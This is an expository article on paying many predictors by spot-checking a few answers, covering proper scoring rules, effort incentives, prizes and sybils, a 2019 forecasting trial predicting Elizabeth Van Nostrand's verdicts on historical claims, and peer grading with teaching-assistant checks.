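# Paying many predictors by checking a few of their answers: incentives, gaming and calibration

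## How the scheme works and what honest work must be paid

Prediction-augmented evaluation extends an expert's judgment to more cases than the expert has time to judge. Other people, or computer programs, predict the expert's judgment of every item on a list. The expert then judges a few items drawn at random, and the organiser pays the predictors according to how close their predictions were on those items. Nobody knows beforehand which items will count, so a predictor who wants the money has some reason to take all of them seriously. The strength of this incentive depends on the payment formula, and the obvious formula is very expensive.

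### Samantha and the hundred papers

The scheme's name and its clearest example come from Ozzie Gooen's forum post *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (2018). Samantha scores research papers for quality from 1 to 10. Her reviews are thorough and many people trust them, but she works too slowly to review every paper. Other people therefore get a month to predict her scores for 100 papers, giving a probability distribution for each. The organiser then picks 10 of the 100 at random for Samantha to review. After several such rounds, outsiders can see how accurate each predictor has been and how best to combine the forecasts. They can then rely on the combined forecasts for the 90 papers she doesn't review each month.

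The papers are the *items*, though an item can also be a scientific claim or a software project. Samantha is the *judge*, the trusted and expensive source of verdicts. In other schemes, the judge is a jury or a procedure such as rerunning an experiment. A *check*, or spot-check, means getting the judge's verdict on an item and scoring the predictions against it. The *check probability*, q, is the chance that the judge checks any given item, which is 10% here.

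The predictors forecast Samantha's verdict, which is not quite the same as the paper's quality. Gooen insisted that even a question about a country's GDP must specify the process that will determine its answer. If Samantha favors papers with long bibliographies, a good predictor will take the number of references into account.

Gooen hoped for two gains. The first, which he called "scaling", is that the predictors cover far more papers than the judge could, and sooner. The second, "amplification", is that the judge's own work improves. With only a few papers to review, she might spend 40 hours on each where an ordinary reviewer spends four, and she can read the arguments that predictors write along the way (which also gives them a chance to persuade her). He expected scaling to matter more, at least early on.

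The checks may not need to be as deep as the 40 hours suggest. A later note, *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, argues that judges should do little research of their own. Suppose the predictors are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen, and that they have put everything they know into their comments. Further research may change the judge's mind, but the predictors' forecast is already the average of the views she might end up with, so for them the extra research only adds luck. On this argument, the judge needs roughly the information the predictors had, and her job is to keep them calibrated. The note concedes that calibration can't be taken for granted and that deeper reviews have other uses. Limiting the judge's research also has a drawback, because a judge who reads only what the predictors wrote lets them choose her evidence.

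Gooen said little about how to pay the predictors. He thought the incentives would be tricky but workable, suggested basing pay on accuracy and the number of predictions, and proposed screening sign-ups to keep out bots. The theory of scoring rules can fill in much of what he left open.

### Why a random check keeps reports honest

Take a simpler question than the full score: will Samantha give this paper 8 or more? Let x be 1 if she does and 0 if she does not, and let p be the probability that the predictor states. The quadratic score is

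S = 1 − (x − p)²

A predictor who says 70% scores 0.91 if the answer is yes and 0.51 if it is no. Suppose 70% is what she really believes. By saying so she expects 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. If she exaggerates to 90% she expects 0.75, and if she claims certainty, 0.70. In general, a predictor who believes b and reports p expects

1 − b(1 − b) − (p − b)²

The middle term is the expected pay she loses because she is uncertain, and her report doesn't affect it. The last term is the expected pay she loses by reporting something other than her belief, and it is zero only when p = b.

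A payment formula with this property is a *proper scoring rule*. Under the standard definition in Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), a rule is proper if a forecaster maximises her expected score by reporting the distribution she believes in, and *strictly* proper if no other report does as well. Meteorologists, economists and psychologists were already using such rules in the 1970s, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

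Many sensible-looking formulas lack the property. If the score uses plain distance, 1 − |x − p|, instead of squared distance, a predictor who believes 70% expects 0.58 for reporting 70% and 0.70 for reporting 100%, so she does best by rounding every belief to 0% or 100%. Gneiting and Raftery warn that "skill scores", which measure a forecaster's average as a fraction of the possible improvement over a reference forecast, are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. For the quadratic rule, the gains from hedging fade as the number of independent forecasts grows, but ten checks are too few for this to help an organiser much.

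The yes-or-no question is a simplification, but the main points also hold for a full distribution over scores from 1 to 10. The organiser can treat the distribution as answers to nine questions (is the score 1 or lower, is it 2 or lower, and so on up to 9), apply the quadratic rule to each and add up the results. The combined rule is proper because each of the nine rules is proper.

Now bring in the draw. With probability q Samantha checks the paper and the organiser pays a × S, where a is a sum in dollars; otherwise the predictor gets nothing for it. Expected pay is

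q × a × [1 − b(1 − b) − (p − b)²]

The factor q × a multiplies everything inside the brackets, so the honest report is best whether Samantha checks one paper in ten or one in ten thousand. But rarer checks make lying cheaper. Reporting 90% instead of an honest 70% costs 0.04 × q × a in expectation, which is only pennies if q is small enough.

This holds only if the draw of papers to check does not depend on the predictor's reports. If Samantha checked only papers to which the predictor had given more than 50%, someone who believed 30% would earn nothing by saying so, but about 0.75 × a, on average, by saying 51%. Letting the judge choose what to check, a variant that Gooen considered, can create the same incentive to misreport.

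The argument also assumes that predictors care about average pay and do not mind risk. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 50% scores 0.75 whatever happens, so a risk-averse predictor can reduce her risk by moving her reports towards 50%, and she may well want to when her pay depends on a few checks. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) describes a remedy from Allen, who extended scoring rules to forecasters of unknown risk aversion by paying them in lottery tickets. The score becomes the probability of winning one fixed prize, so anyone who would rather win than lose wants the highest chance of winning, however much she dislikes risk.

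### The price of care

A proper scoring rule can secure honest reports with small payments, because it gives a predictor no reason to misstate what she believes. But a predictor who has not read any of the papers can honestly report that she has no idea, so getting her to read them takes larger payments.

Suppose careful work on a paper costs the predictor c, in time or money, and raises her expected score on that paper by Δ. The work earns her an extra q × a × Δ on average, so she will do it only if

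q × a × Δ ≥ c, or a ≥ c / (qΔ)

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) builds its theory around this same Δ, the gain in expected score from forecasting with what one has learned instead of with what everybody already knew. For the quadratic rule, Δ is the variance of the predictor's beliefs after reading, so it is large when reading moves her forecasts far from the base rate and near zero when they stay close to it.

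Suppose Samantha gives 8 or more to 27.5% of papers, and everyone knows it. A predictor who reads nothing should report 27.5% for every paper, which gives her an expected score of 0.80. If she reads carefully, she can sort the papers into two equal halves, one where each paper has a 50% chance of getting 8 or more and one where each has a 5% chance. Her expected score is then 0.75 on the first half and 0.95 on the second, or 0.85 overall. So Δ is only 0.05, even though she has real knowledge of the papers.

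If careful reading costs her $2 a paper and q is 0.1, then a must be at least 2 / (0.1 × 0.05) = $400 for each checked paper. With ten checks and an average score of 0.85, she can expect $3,400 for reading that cost her $200.

She would have received $3,200 of her $3,400 without reading anything, because ten checks at $400 each with a score of 0.80 pay that much. The organiser needs a $200 difference between the careful and the idle predictor, and the plain quadratic rule creates it by paying both of them at least $3,200. Ten careful predictors would cost $34,000.

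Checking fewer answers does not reduce expected pay per predictor. Whenever the organiser divides q by ten, she has to multiply a by ten, so expected pay stays at 100 × c × 0.85 / Δ. (Dividing a checked item's score by its check probability is called inverse-probability weighting. It also keeps incentives equal across items when some are more likely to be checked than others.) Rare checks save Samantha time, but they make the predictors' income riskier, since at q = 0.01 the whole month's pay depends on roughly one paper.

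A different formula can raise Δ to one half at most. Li and colleagues prove this limit for any proper rule that scores a single question between 0 and 1. Δ reaches one half only when the question has even odds and a reading settles it completely, and even then a would have to be $40 for each checked paper. The limit on Δ depends on the scores being bounded, because otherwise an organiser could make Δ as large as she liked by multiplying every score.

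### Fines, and why organisers turn to prizes

The obvious fix is to subtract 0.80 from the score before paying. If the organiser pays $400 × (S − 0.80) per check, the idle predictor expects nothing and the careful one expects about $20 per check, or $200 in all, which just covers the cost of her work.

Some of those payments are negative. The careful and honest predictor scores 0.75 and owes $20 whenever the draw picks a paper she put at 50%. If it picks a paper she put at 5% and that paper got a high score, she owes $281. Over ten checks, she still ends the month in debt about one time in six.

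Few organisers can collect such debts. Under *limited liability*, predictors can be paid nothing but cannot be fined, and this constraint applies to most of what follows. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Spot Check Equivalence* that an organiser who punishes bad work harshly enough can motivate effort while checking only a small fraction of the tasks, but that in most real applications payments cannot go below zero.

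Keeping the formula but dropping the fines would remove the incentive to answer honestly. Suppose the organiser pays 400 × (S − 0.80) when that is positive and zero otherwise. On a paper at even odds, an honest 50% then always earns nothing, while a flat "no" earns $80 half the time. "No" is also the best answer on a 5% paper. The careful predictor should therefore answer "no" to everything, which earns her an expected $58 per check. The idle predictor can do the same, so reading the papers no longer increases expected pay. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) gives the general warning that cutting off a sum of proper scores at zero and at a budget may leave a rule that is no longer proper.

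A "V-shaped" scoring rule avoids fines and still saves most of the money. Li and colleagues show that this kind of rule gives the strongest incentive to learn. The expected score is lowest for someone who believes exactly the base rate, and it rises in a straight line as belief moves away from the base rate in either direction. For Samantha's papers, the rule works like a choice between two bets, in which the predictor says whether a paper is more or less likely than usual to get a high score. If she says more likely, she scores 1 if the paper gets a high score and 0 otherwise. If she says less likely, she scores 0.38 if the paper does not get a high score and 0 otherwise. The two bets are equally good to someone who knows only the base rate, but not to someone who has read the paper. Δ rises from 0.05 to about 0.155, so a falls to about $129.

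The table sets the three formulas side by side for the careful, honest predictor.

| Her belief, and the verdict | Share of checks | Quadratic, a = $400 | Quadratic less 0.80 | V-shaped, a = $129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, high score | 25% | $300 | −$20 | $129 |
| 50%, no high score | 25% | $300 | −$20 | $0 |
| 5%, no high score | 47.5% | $399 | $79 | $49 |
| 5%, high score | 2.5% | $39 | −$281 | $0 |
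| Expected total, ten checks | | about $3,400 | about $200 | about $550 |
| Same total for an idle predictor | | about $3,200 | about $0 | about $350 |

The gap between careful and idle work is $200 in every column, but the amount the organiser pays on top of it differs. Among the papers on minimising payment without fines, *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) studies the case with strict limited liability and no ceiling on the largest payment.

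The V-shaped rule has drawbacks. The organiser must know the base rate or estimate it from a sample. The predictor also has no reason to state a probability, since only the side of the base rate matters, and this is a serious loss if the organiser wanted probabilities. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule restores the reason, though a weak one. The quadratic rule doesn't require knowing the base rate, and its worst case is within a constant factor of the best possible among such rules. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds settings in which the quadratic or logarithmic rule is the best choice for getting people to seek information. The quadratic rule is therefore a reasonable but expensive default for an organiser who doesn't know the base rate.

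The usual solution is to award prizes. *High-Effort Crowds* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023) illustrates the problem with a worker whose full effort costs $10 and earns an average score of 10, while nine-tenths of the effort costs $9 and earns 9.9. To make the last dollar of effort worthwhile, the organiser has to pay $10 per point, so the worker collects $100 for $10 of work. Subtracting a constant from the payment would bring it down to $10 on average, but workers with unlucky scores would then owe money. The paper proposes paying by rank instead. Comparing workers with one another cancels out whatever everybody scores without trying, so it has the same effect as the subtraction but leaves nobody owing money. The organiser also knows the total bill before the contest starts.

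Paying by rank can save a lot of money. In Zhang and Schoenebeck's idealised model, there are many identical workers who are indifferent to risk and whose scores follow a bell curve. The best rank-based payment then gives an equal sum to everyone above a certain rank, which reduces the total bill to what the work cost the workers. For twenty predictors of Samantha's verdicts, that would be $4,000, compared with $68,000 under the plain quadratic rule. The prizes must still add up to at least the workers' total costs. If an $80 prize induces ten people to put in $10 of effort each, they lose $2 each on average, and sensible people won't take part.

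When workers compete for a prize, the number of checks also affects how much the organiser must pay. Xu and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which two workers compete for a single prize. Effort e costs a worker e², and her score is her effort plus noise. Part of the noise has variance 1 and remains however many tasks the organiser checks. The rest has variance σ², which shrinks as the organiser checks more tasks. More noise makes the result depend more on luck, so the organiser must offer a larger prize to get the same effort. To get effort e from both workers, the prize must be 4e√(π(σ² + 1)), or their joint cost of 2e² if that is larger. For one unit of effort each, at a joint cost of 2, the prize must be about 7.1 with perfect checking and 14.2 if checking fewer tasks raises σ² to 3.

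The extreme version is the *top-prize rule*, which rewards only the best scorer or the best few. It is popular because it is cheap and simple. But it is not proper, even when the scores come from a proper scoring rule, because a predictor who wants to finish first may do better with a bold forecast than with an honest one.

Nearly any payment formula is vulnerable to *sybils*, which are multiple identities controlled by the same participant. Under the plain quadratic rule, each account earns $3,200 for submitting the base rate without reading anything, so a participant with ten accounts makes $32,000. Under a top-prize rule, each extra account is another chance to win.

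### Four questions for any such scheme

The example of Samantha's papers used convenient values for c and Δ, but real organisers rarely know either. Some never work out what their formula pays a participant who does no work. Four questions cover most of what can go wrong.

- **Does effort pay?** The test is whether q × a × Δ exceeds c for the people who actually take part, or, in a contest, whether careful work moves a predictor's chance of a prize by enough to be worth the trouble.
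- **Does honesty pay?** A proper scoring rule with a random draw secures it. Prizes, forgiven fines and rescaled scores can each undo it.
- **Can predictors foresee the checks, or steer them?** A predictor who can tell which ten papers Samantha will open needs to read only ten. One who can influence the choice, or the verdict, may not need to read any.
- **What do the checks prove about the unchecked items?** If the draw is random, accuracy on the checked papers is a fair estimate of accuracy on the rest, but ten papers make a very small sample. With the numbers above, the predictor who read nothing outscores the careful one about one time in five over ten checks; if Samantha reviewed all hundred papers, it would happen well under one time in a hundred. Calibration alone settles little, because the idle predictor, with her 27.5% for every paper, is perfectly calibrated too.

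## A small trial: predicting one researcher's verdicts on historical claims

In 2019 a small team tried the scheme with Elizabeth Van Nostrand as the judge. She is an independent researcher who writes "epistemic spot checks", blog posts in which she tests how far a book can be trusted by looking into some of its claims. Even the quick ones take her a long time. In her post on the trial, *Epistemic Spot Check* (2019), she describes the hope that prediction markets could partly replace her investigations if a crowd got good at predicting her verdicts. The trial used *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of why the Industrial Revolution happened when and where it did. The team collected the predictions on Foretold, an online platform where people forecast with full probability distributions.

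### How the trial ran

The organisers describe the design in *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, from December 2019. Van Nostrand picked ten claims from the book, for example that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation favoured industry more than the continent's did. She added a question about the book's overall reliability. She rated each claim from 1 to 10 for its importance to the book's thesis, and these ratings set how much each claim counted.

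Next she spent three minutes per claim on a first estimate, her *prior*. This was usually a distribution, from 0% to 100%, over what her credence in the claim would be after ten more hours of research.

The forecasters had a few weeks to predict what the researcher would conclude after spending about 45 minutes on each claim. They didn't know which claims she would judge. They could post comments with their reasons and sources.

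Van Nostrand had six hours for judging, and a random number generator picked eight of the ten claims for her. Before she started, the organisers gave her the forecasters' comments with the evidence left in and the opinions taken out. For example, one forecaster had written that the claim about the legal climate was more likely true than not, because the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had curbed the monarch and strengthened the merchants. She saw only the historical evidence from that comment. After reaching her verdicts, she could read all the predictions and revise, but she didn't change any verdicts.

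The last step was to test the judge's consistency. She spent three more hours on each of two randomly chosen claims. For the other six, she waited a week, reread her notes and gave a fresh verdict. The organisers found her highly consistent, so the forecasters had a stable target, though her verdicts could still have been wrong.

The forecasters came from a mailing list of people interested in forecasting experiments. The organisers had found them through other forecasting platforms and events close to the effective altruism movement. After the trial, the team decided to rerun a simplified version with crowdworkers from Positly, a site that supplies people for small online tasks.

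### How close the forecasts came

The organisers scored forecasts with a version of the logarithmic rule, which in its simplest form is

S = log p

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The rule is proper, like the quadratic score, but it has no floor, so a forecaster who gave the truth almost no chance can lose any amount. A perfect score is 0. The group's forecast, or aggregate, was a simple average of everyone's final predictions.

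| | Van Nostrand's priors | Crowdworkers | Mailing-list forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | not reported | 19 |
| Average log score | about −4 | about −4 | −0.5 |
| Knew who would judge | | no | yes |
| Pay | | about $15 an hour, plus $35 for each of the best three | base sum, plus a bonus for beating the aggregate |

The organisers compare a score of −0.5 to giving 70% to something that then happens, and a score of −4 to giving it about 5%. They warn that the comparison is loose, because the trial scored whole distributions. The percentages fit base-2 logarithms; with natural logarithms they would be 61% and 2%.

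They also plotted both groups' scores over time with bands of one standard error. When they widened the bands to 95% intervals, the two overlapped for 80 to 90% of the run. This overlap is unsurprising with only eight judged claims, and it makes the difference between the groups look weaker than it was. Some claims were harder than others for both groups, and this variation accounts for much of the bands' width. The mailing-list group scored higher on all eight claims, which would happen about one time in 256 if the groups were equally good and each claim were a coin toss.

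So these 19 people very probably predicted Van Nostrand better than these crowdworkers, but the reason is much less clear. The 19 spent more effort, knew whose verdict they were predicting, and used more flexible distributions that protect against large losses. One commenter added that they might share some of Van Nostrand's biases because they came from similar circles. Shared biases would help them match her verdicts without bringing them closer to the historical truth, though the commenter doubted that this explained much.

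The improvement on her priors may also overstate what the forecasters knew. A log score of −4 usually means that a forecast was too narrow and missed, and three-minute guesses are easy to beat. The organisers suspect that most of the forecasters' value may have come from adding uncertainty, which averaging two or three distributions would already have done. They note that mixing the forecasts with a flat distribution would have improved them. A fairer baseline would have been Van Nostrand's own priors mixed with a flat distribution. If that baseline had scored close to −0.5, the forecasters would have added little knowledge of history.

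This was also the third attempt. According to a footnote in *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the aggregate predicted her verdicts poorly in two earlier trials with about a tenth of the forecasting effort.

### What a predicted claim cost

The organisers estimated that an aggregate forecast from the 19 people cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly would have. This estimate includes the value of everyone's time, based on a survey of participants, but not the organisers' own work. They also estimated that the forecast provided 72 or 73% as much information per unit of cost as she did, which implies that it provided about 87% as much information in total.

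The crowdworkers' value was negative. Their forecasts gave the average of her verdict less probability than her own priors had, so relying on them would have been worse than relying on her three-minute guesses. Their log score was still slightly higher than hers. The organisers think the crowdworkers sometimes matched the spread of her verdicts better, which would explain the higher score.

The scheme could still be useful with a ratio below one, since forecasters can work in parallel and Van Nostrand can't. She also reported informally that the forecasters' comments saved her between nothing and an hour per claim. But checking a smaller share of claims would not lower the 120%. The organisers say they would have to raise the rewards in proportion if they added claims beyond what she could judge, which agrees with the arithmetic for Samantha's papers. At the trial's prices, predicting 100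 claims would cost as much as having Van Nostrand research 120. The scheme saves money only with a more expensive judge or cheaper forecasting. One organiser said in the comments that Van Nostrand's time was rather inexpensive compared with that of other judges they might use.

Forecasting could probably be much cheaper if the organiser stopped after a handful of predictions on each claim, since most of the improvement came from the first two. This may not work elsewhere, because the person who answered first on most questions was also one of the best forecasters in the trial. Later forecasters could also see the current aggregate and may have stayed close to it.

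An average can also hide errors on the cases that matter most. The organisers imagine a venture capitalist whose crowd always predicts "no investment" and is right 99 times in 100, but misses the one startup worth more than all the rest. They saw no link between a claim's importance and its difficulty in their own data, but eight claims from one book are weak evidence.

### Paying people to beat the crowd

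The bonus for the mailing-list forecasters was proportional to how far they outperformed the aggregate. Under the plain quadratic rule, an idle predictor earned nearly as much as a careful one. The bonus deals with this problem because someone who just copies the aggregate doesn't outperform it, and so gets no bonus.

In a comment on *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, one of the organisers works through a close relative of this formula, in which each forecaster's pay is her score minus the score of the person before her:

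payment = ln(pₜ) − ln(pₜ₋₁)

Here pₜ is the probability that forecaster number t gave to the outcome that occurred. If a forecaster moves the forecast from 50% to 70%, she gains 0.34 if the event happens and loses 0.51 if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is 70%, she therefore expects to gain 0.08. In the sum of all payments, everything cancels except the last score minus the first, so the total depends on how much the crowd improved the forecast, not on how many people took part.

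The comment shows that this is a prediction market in another form. An automated dealer sells shares that pay $1 if a given outcome occurs. With xᵢ shares sold on each outcome i, the dealer has collected

C = b ln(Σ exp(xᵢ / b))

where b sets how far a purchase moves the price. The prices of the outcomes always add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities.

A reader objected that the trial's forecasters had nothing to lose, so they could make only extreme predictions and hope for a big win, or use fake accounts to drag the average down. An organiser replied that overconfidence shouldn't pay because the rule was proper and the possible winnings were capped. But forgiving losses makes overconfidence pay, as it did for Samantha's papers. In the example above, a forecaster whose losses are forgiven earns 0.24 on average by honestly reporting 70%, and 0.48 by recklessly reporting 99%.

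Another reader pointed out that without fines, people will answer questions they know nothing about, and that a capped bonus may leave too little difference in pay between hard work and guessing. The organisers conceded that a proper scoring rule doesn't make the whole system proper. They said a base sum plus a bonus had worked because they could choose the participants. In an open system, they would make newcomers build up a record before earning anything.

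Paying people to beat the aggregate also discourages them from sharing information, which the organisers list among the trial's problems. A forecaster who shares a useful source improves everyone else's forecasts and so reduces their own bonus. Several people wrote detailed comments anyway, possibly because they knew Van Nostrand would read them. But the comments also let forecasters choose some of her evidence, even if their stated opinions are removed. Van Nostrand left her verdicts unchanged after seeing the predictions, but this doesn't rule out such influence, because she had seen the evidence before she judged. The organisers considered measuring the effect by rerunning the trial on questions with known answers and hiding the comments from her.

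### Is this more than hiring people?

The longest objection in the comments was to the word "amplification", which the organisers had borrowed from an AI alignment proposal for extending a person's judgment. The commenter argued that an employer with 100 questions can also amplify themselves, in a trivial sense, by hiring ten people to answer ten questions each and paying them by how good the work looks. The commenter thought forecasting might add very little to this, because judging research is usually much easier than doing it, and an employer who can recognise good work doesn't need a scoring rule. An employee who thinks the boss is biased can also argue the point and may earn credit for it, while a forecaster earns money only by predicting the bias.

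The commenter also doubted that forecasters would have much use for private information. It would give a forecaster an advantage only if few others knew it and the judge was likely to discover it during her research.

The organisers weren't sure that "amplification" was the right word. They argued that forecasters can see and improve on the current best guess, and that the method produces statistics on accuracy and calibration that ordinary employment doesn't. It could also let junior researchers show their skill without knowing the right people. These are advantages for someone with thousands of questions and no time to read reports. For a few dozen questions, hiring looks better, and the trial offers no evidence against that because nobody compared the two methods.

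The same commenter noted that the scheme can't reward clear explanations, or research on topics that the judge never examines. The organisers agreed with both points, at least for Foretold as it then was. For explanations, they suggested paying for comments that good predictors upvote. The point about topics is only half right, because the random draw gives forecasters a reason to work on every claim on the list. But forecasters have no reason to look into questions that aren't on the list, while a hired researcher could propose new ones.

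### Did the money matter?

Nobody knows how much the payments increased the forecasters' effort. When asked what motivated them, the forecasters ranked interesting questions first, higher payouts second and usefulness to the organisers last. The organisers also found that the rewards had been too small and the scoring too harsh. They doubled the payments after seeing the results, so the forecasters had done their work under the smaller offer.

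This trial barely tested the random draw, because Van Nostrand judged eight of the ten claims. A forecaster who skipped a claim at random had an 80% chance of being caught. If she had judged eight out of 100, the chance would have been 8%. A better test would randomly assign similar forecasters to the two check rates, tell them the odds in advance, and compare their accuracy. It would need far more than 19 people unless the difference in accuracy was very large.

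## Students grading students, with a teaching assistant checking some papers

In peer grading, students mark one another's essays. This saves teaching assistants (TAs) work, and students can learn from reading their classmates' writing. The essays are the items, a TA is the judge, and the students are the predictors. Their reward is usually a share of their own course grade.

Students who mark each other's essays can skip the reading and give every essay roughly the average mark. Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown (2024) point out in *Mechanical TA 2* that this gets past the usual safeguards. Appeals discourage marks that are too low, TAs who reread the best-marked essays discourage marks that are too high, and some systems reward students whose marks are close to their classmates'.

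### Paying students to agree with each other

*Peer prediction* pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's, so it doesn't need a TA. In the simplest version, output agreement, two students grade the same essay and each earns a reward if their grades match.

Suppose Ana and Ben each grade an essay as good or poor. Half of all essays are good, and a student who reads an essay grades it correctly 80% of the time. If both read it, they agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Each earns 10 points if their grades match, and each would give up 0.6 points to avoid the effort of reading.

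If Ben reads, Ana expects 6.8 − 0.6 = 6.2 points from reading and only 5 from guessing, so she does better by reading too. The same is true for Ben if Ana reads. Both reading is therefore an *equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour.

Suppose half the essays are neat, anyone can tell which ones at a glance, and neatness is unrelated to quality. If Ben calls the neat essays good and the messy ones poor, Ana can match him every time by doing the same.

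| Ana's expected points | Ben reads | Ben goes by neatness |
|---|---|---|
| Ana reads | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| Ana goes by neatness | 5.0 | 10.0 |

Grading by neatness is also an equilibrium, and it earns both students a far higher reward than reading the essays does. They would earn just as much by calling every essay good.

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a correction that partly solves the "always good" problem. It subtracts the rate at which two students' grades would match if they came from different essays. Students who always say "good" match even on different essays, so their reward falls to zero. But the correction lowers Ana and Ben's reward by 5 points whether they read the essays or grade by neatness, because half of the grades are "good" either way. Reading now earns 1.8 points before accounting for the effort, and grading by neatness earns 5.

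Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that for any payment formula that uses only the students' reports, and that a teacher can run without knowing how those reports are distributed, there is a setting in which all the students would be better off if none of them read the papers. In such a setting, an easily observed signal, such as neatness, follows exactly the same statistical pattern as the judgments of careful readers. The formula must then pay the same for both, and the students who didn't read have saved themselves the effort.

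It is less clear how easily real students would settle on a signal that takes little effort to observe. Gao and colleagues report that participants in peer prediction experiments told the truth in some studies and colluded on uninformative answers in another. The same three researchers published a journal version, *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth* (2019), and a summary of it in 2020. In the summary, they concede that a large class is unlikely to agree on one superficial feature to grade by, but suggest that students who consider several at once, such as length, references and spelling mistakes, could still give similar marks.

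### Rewarding agreement with the TA

A teaching assistant can check some of the essays. Gao and colleagues ask whether also using peer prediction reduces the number of checks the teacher needs.

In the model, each essay has a hidden quality. A student can make the effort to read the essay and get an informative signal of its quality, or get another signal without effort. In the simplest case, this second signal is unrelated to quality and is the same for every student, like neatness in the example. A TA grades the essay with probability q. The TA can make mistakes but isn't biased, and a student who knew the TA would grade the essay would prefer to read it. The teacher doesn't care how many points she gives out and only wants to keep q low.

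The paper compares two schemes. Both reward students on checked essays according to how well their grades match the TA's. On unchecked essays, the hybrid scheme uses peer prediction, while the simple scheme gives everyone a constant reward.

They also require the simple scheme to make reading and reporting honestly a *dominant strategy*, which means that it is best for a student whatever the others do. The hybrid has to meet a weaker standard, which is that reading and reporting honestly is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium is better for any student.

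In the simple scheme, unchecked essays pay the same whatever the student does, so only the checks matter. Suppose the TA grades correctly 90% of the time and agreeing with the TA earns 10 points. A student who reads agrees with the TA 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, and a student who goes by neatness agrees 50% of the time. The lowest sufficient q makes the two equally attractive:

7.4q − 0.6 = 5q, so q = 0.6 / 2.4 = 25%

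This is the usual condition that the expected reward for effort must cover its cost.

In the hybrid scheme, a match with a classmate on an unchecked essay also earns 10 points. If everyone reads, each student expects 7.4q + 6.8(1 − q) − 0.6 per essay. If everyone goes by neatness, each expects 5q + 10(1 − q). Students do better by all reading only if q is above 68%. To break up the neatness equilibrium, the teacher would have to raise q to 76%, so that a student would want to read even while the rest of the class went by neatness. The hybrid therefore needs a q of at least 68%, compared with 25% for the simple scheme. Using the Dasgupta and Ghosh correction on the unchecked essays changes neither the 68% nor the 76% threshold, since it subtracts the same 5 points from everybody.

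The general proof follows the same two routes:

- **Breaking up the lazy equilibrium.** A student who starts reading while everyone else goes by neatness no longer matches her classmates on the unchecked essays. The checks have to make up for this loss as well as for her effort.
- **Making it pay less than reading.** On unchecked essays, going by neatness pays a class at least as well as reading does. The checks have to make up this difference as well as the effort.

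In the simple scheme, the checks only have to make up for the effort of reading. The hybrid therefore needs at least as many checks if the lazy equilibrium exists and would pay at least as well as honest reading when reading takes no effort and there are no checks. Gao and colleagues examine peer-prediction schemes from twelve papers and find that all of them meet this condition, assuming everyone shares a signal that takes little effort to get and makes each grade equally likely.

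The theorem doesn't cover schemes that rely on knowing the distribution of students' signals, or a design by de Alfaro and colleagues (2015) that arranges students in a tree. In that design, TAs check the students at the top, and everyone else earns rewards for agreeing with the layer above. Honest grading is the only equilibrium if the top layer has a strong enough incentive and all students know which layer they are in.

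The result also depends heavily on the standard the hybrid has to meet. The table above shows that reading is already an equilibrium without checks. If a teacher could count on students to read whenever their classmates did, the hybrid would need no checks in this example, while the simple scheme would still need 25%. So the theorem matters most to a teacher who expects students to settle into the lazy equilibrium.

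### The reply: how many checks is peer prediction worth?

In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu and colleagues try to refute, or at least qualify, the claim in the 2016 paper's subtitle that peer prediction "makes things worse". They object that the 2016 model adds up rewards essay by essay instead of ranking the students, fixes the size of the rewards, and assumes that lazy students all see the same low-effort signal.

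The complaint about the size of the rewards is correct, but the simple scheme still needs fewer checks when rewards are larger. If agreeing with the TA earned 100 points instead of 10, the TA would need to check only 2.5% of essays under the simple scheme. Under the hybrid, the TA would need to check 14% if matches between classmates still earned 10 points, and 58% if they also earned 100. A teacher may not be able to raise the rewards this far, because marks for grading can make up only part of a course grade. Xu and colleagues leave rewards with an upper limit to future work.

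Paying students by rank often gets the same effort for less money, as the first section explained, but it doesn't make the lazy equilibrium less attractive. If the total prize money is fixed and the students are alike, each expects the same share whether they all read the papers or all grade by neatness. Each is therefore better off when nobody reads, by exactly the effort saved.

The third and most serious complaint, from Xu and colleagues, is that the theorem assumes most of its conclusion. If reading takes no effort, the simple scheme works with any positive share of checks. A peer-prediction scheme in which the lazy equilibrium pays best even then can't replace even the smallest share of checks, so there is little reason to expect it to help. Gao and colleagues did verify this condition for each scheme, but they assumed a perfectly shared signal.

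With a less perfect signal, the outcome depends on how often students who skim agree with each other. In the example, reading earns a student 6.2 points when everyone reads, so skimming is more attractive only if two skimmers agree more than 62% of the time. A teacher could measure this rate by asking some students to grade after a ten-second look. Xu and colleagues accept that signals that take little effort to get are common in practice. For instance, a reviewer can judge an article by its list of authors, and people can rate chatbot answers by how authoritative they sound.

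The measure they propose expresses the strength of a peer-prediction scheme as a share of checks. The benchmark is a scheme that checks a random share X of the tasks against the truth and scores each worker on those tasks alone. The *spot-check equivalence* of a peer-prediction scheme M is

SCE(M) = the largest X for which f(M) ≥ f(checking a share X)

where f measures how good a scheme is. A value of 1 means that M does as well as checking everything, and a value of 0 means that it does no better than paying people at random.

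An organiser would most like f to measure how little she has to pay for a given level of effort. This is hard to compute, so Xu and colleagues suggest two substitutes. *Sensitivity* is the rise in a worker's average score per unit of extra effort, divided by the standard deviation of the score. *Measurement integrity* is the correlation between workers' scores and the true quality of their work. They prove that the two are proportional when there are many workers and both quality and scores follow bell curves. In the contest between two workers from the first section, both measures equal 1/√(σ² + 1), where σ² is the noise that more checking reduces. The required prize is inversely proportional to this value, unless covering the workers' costs requires a larger one.

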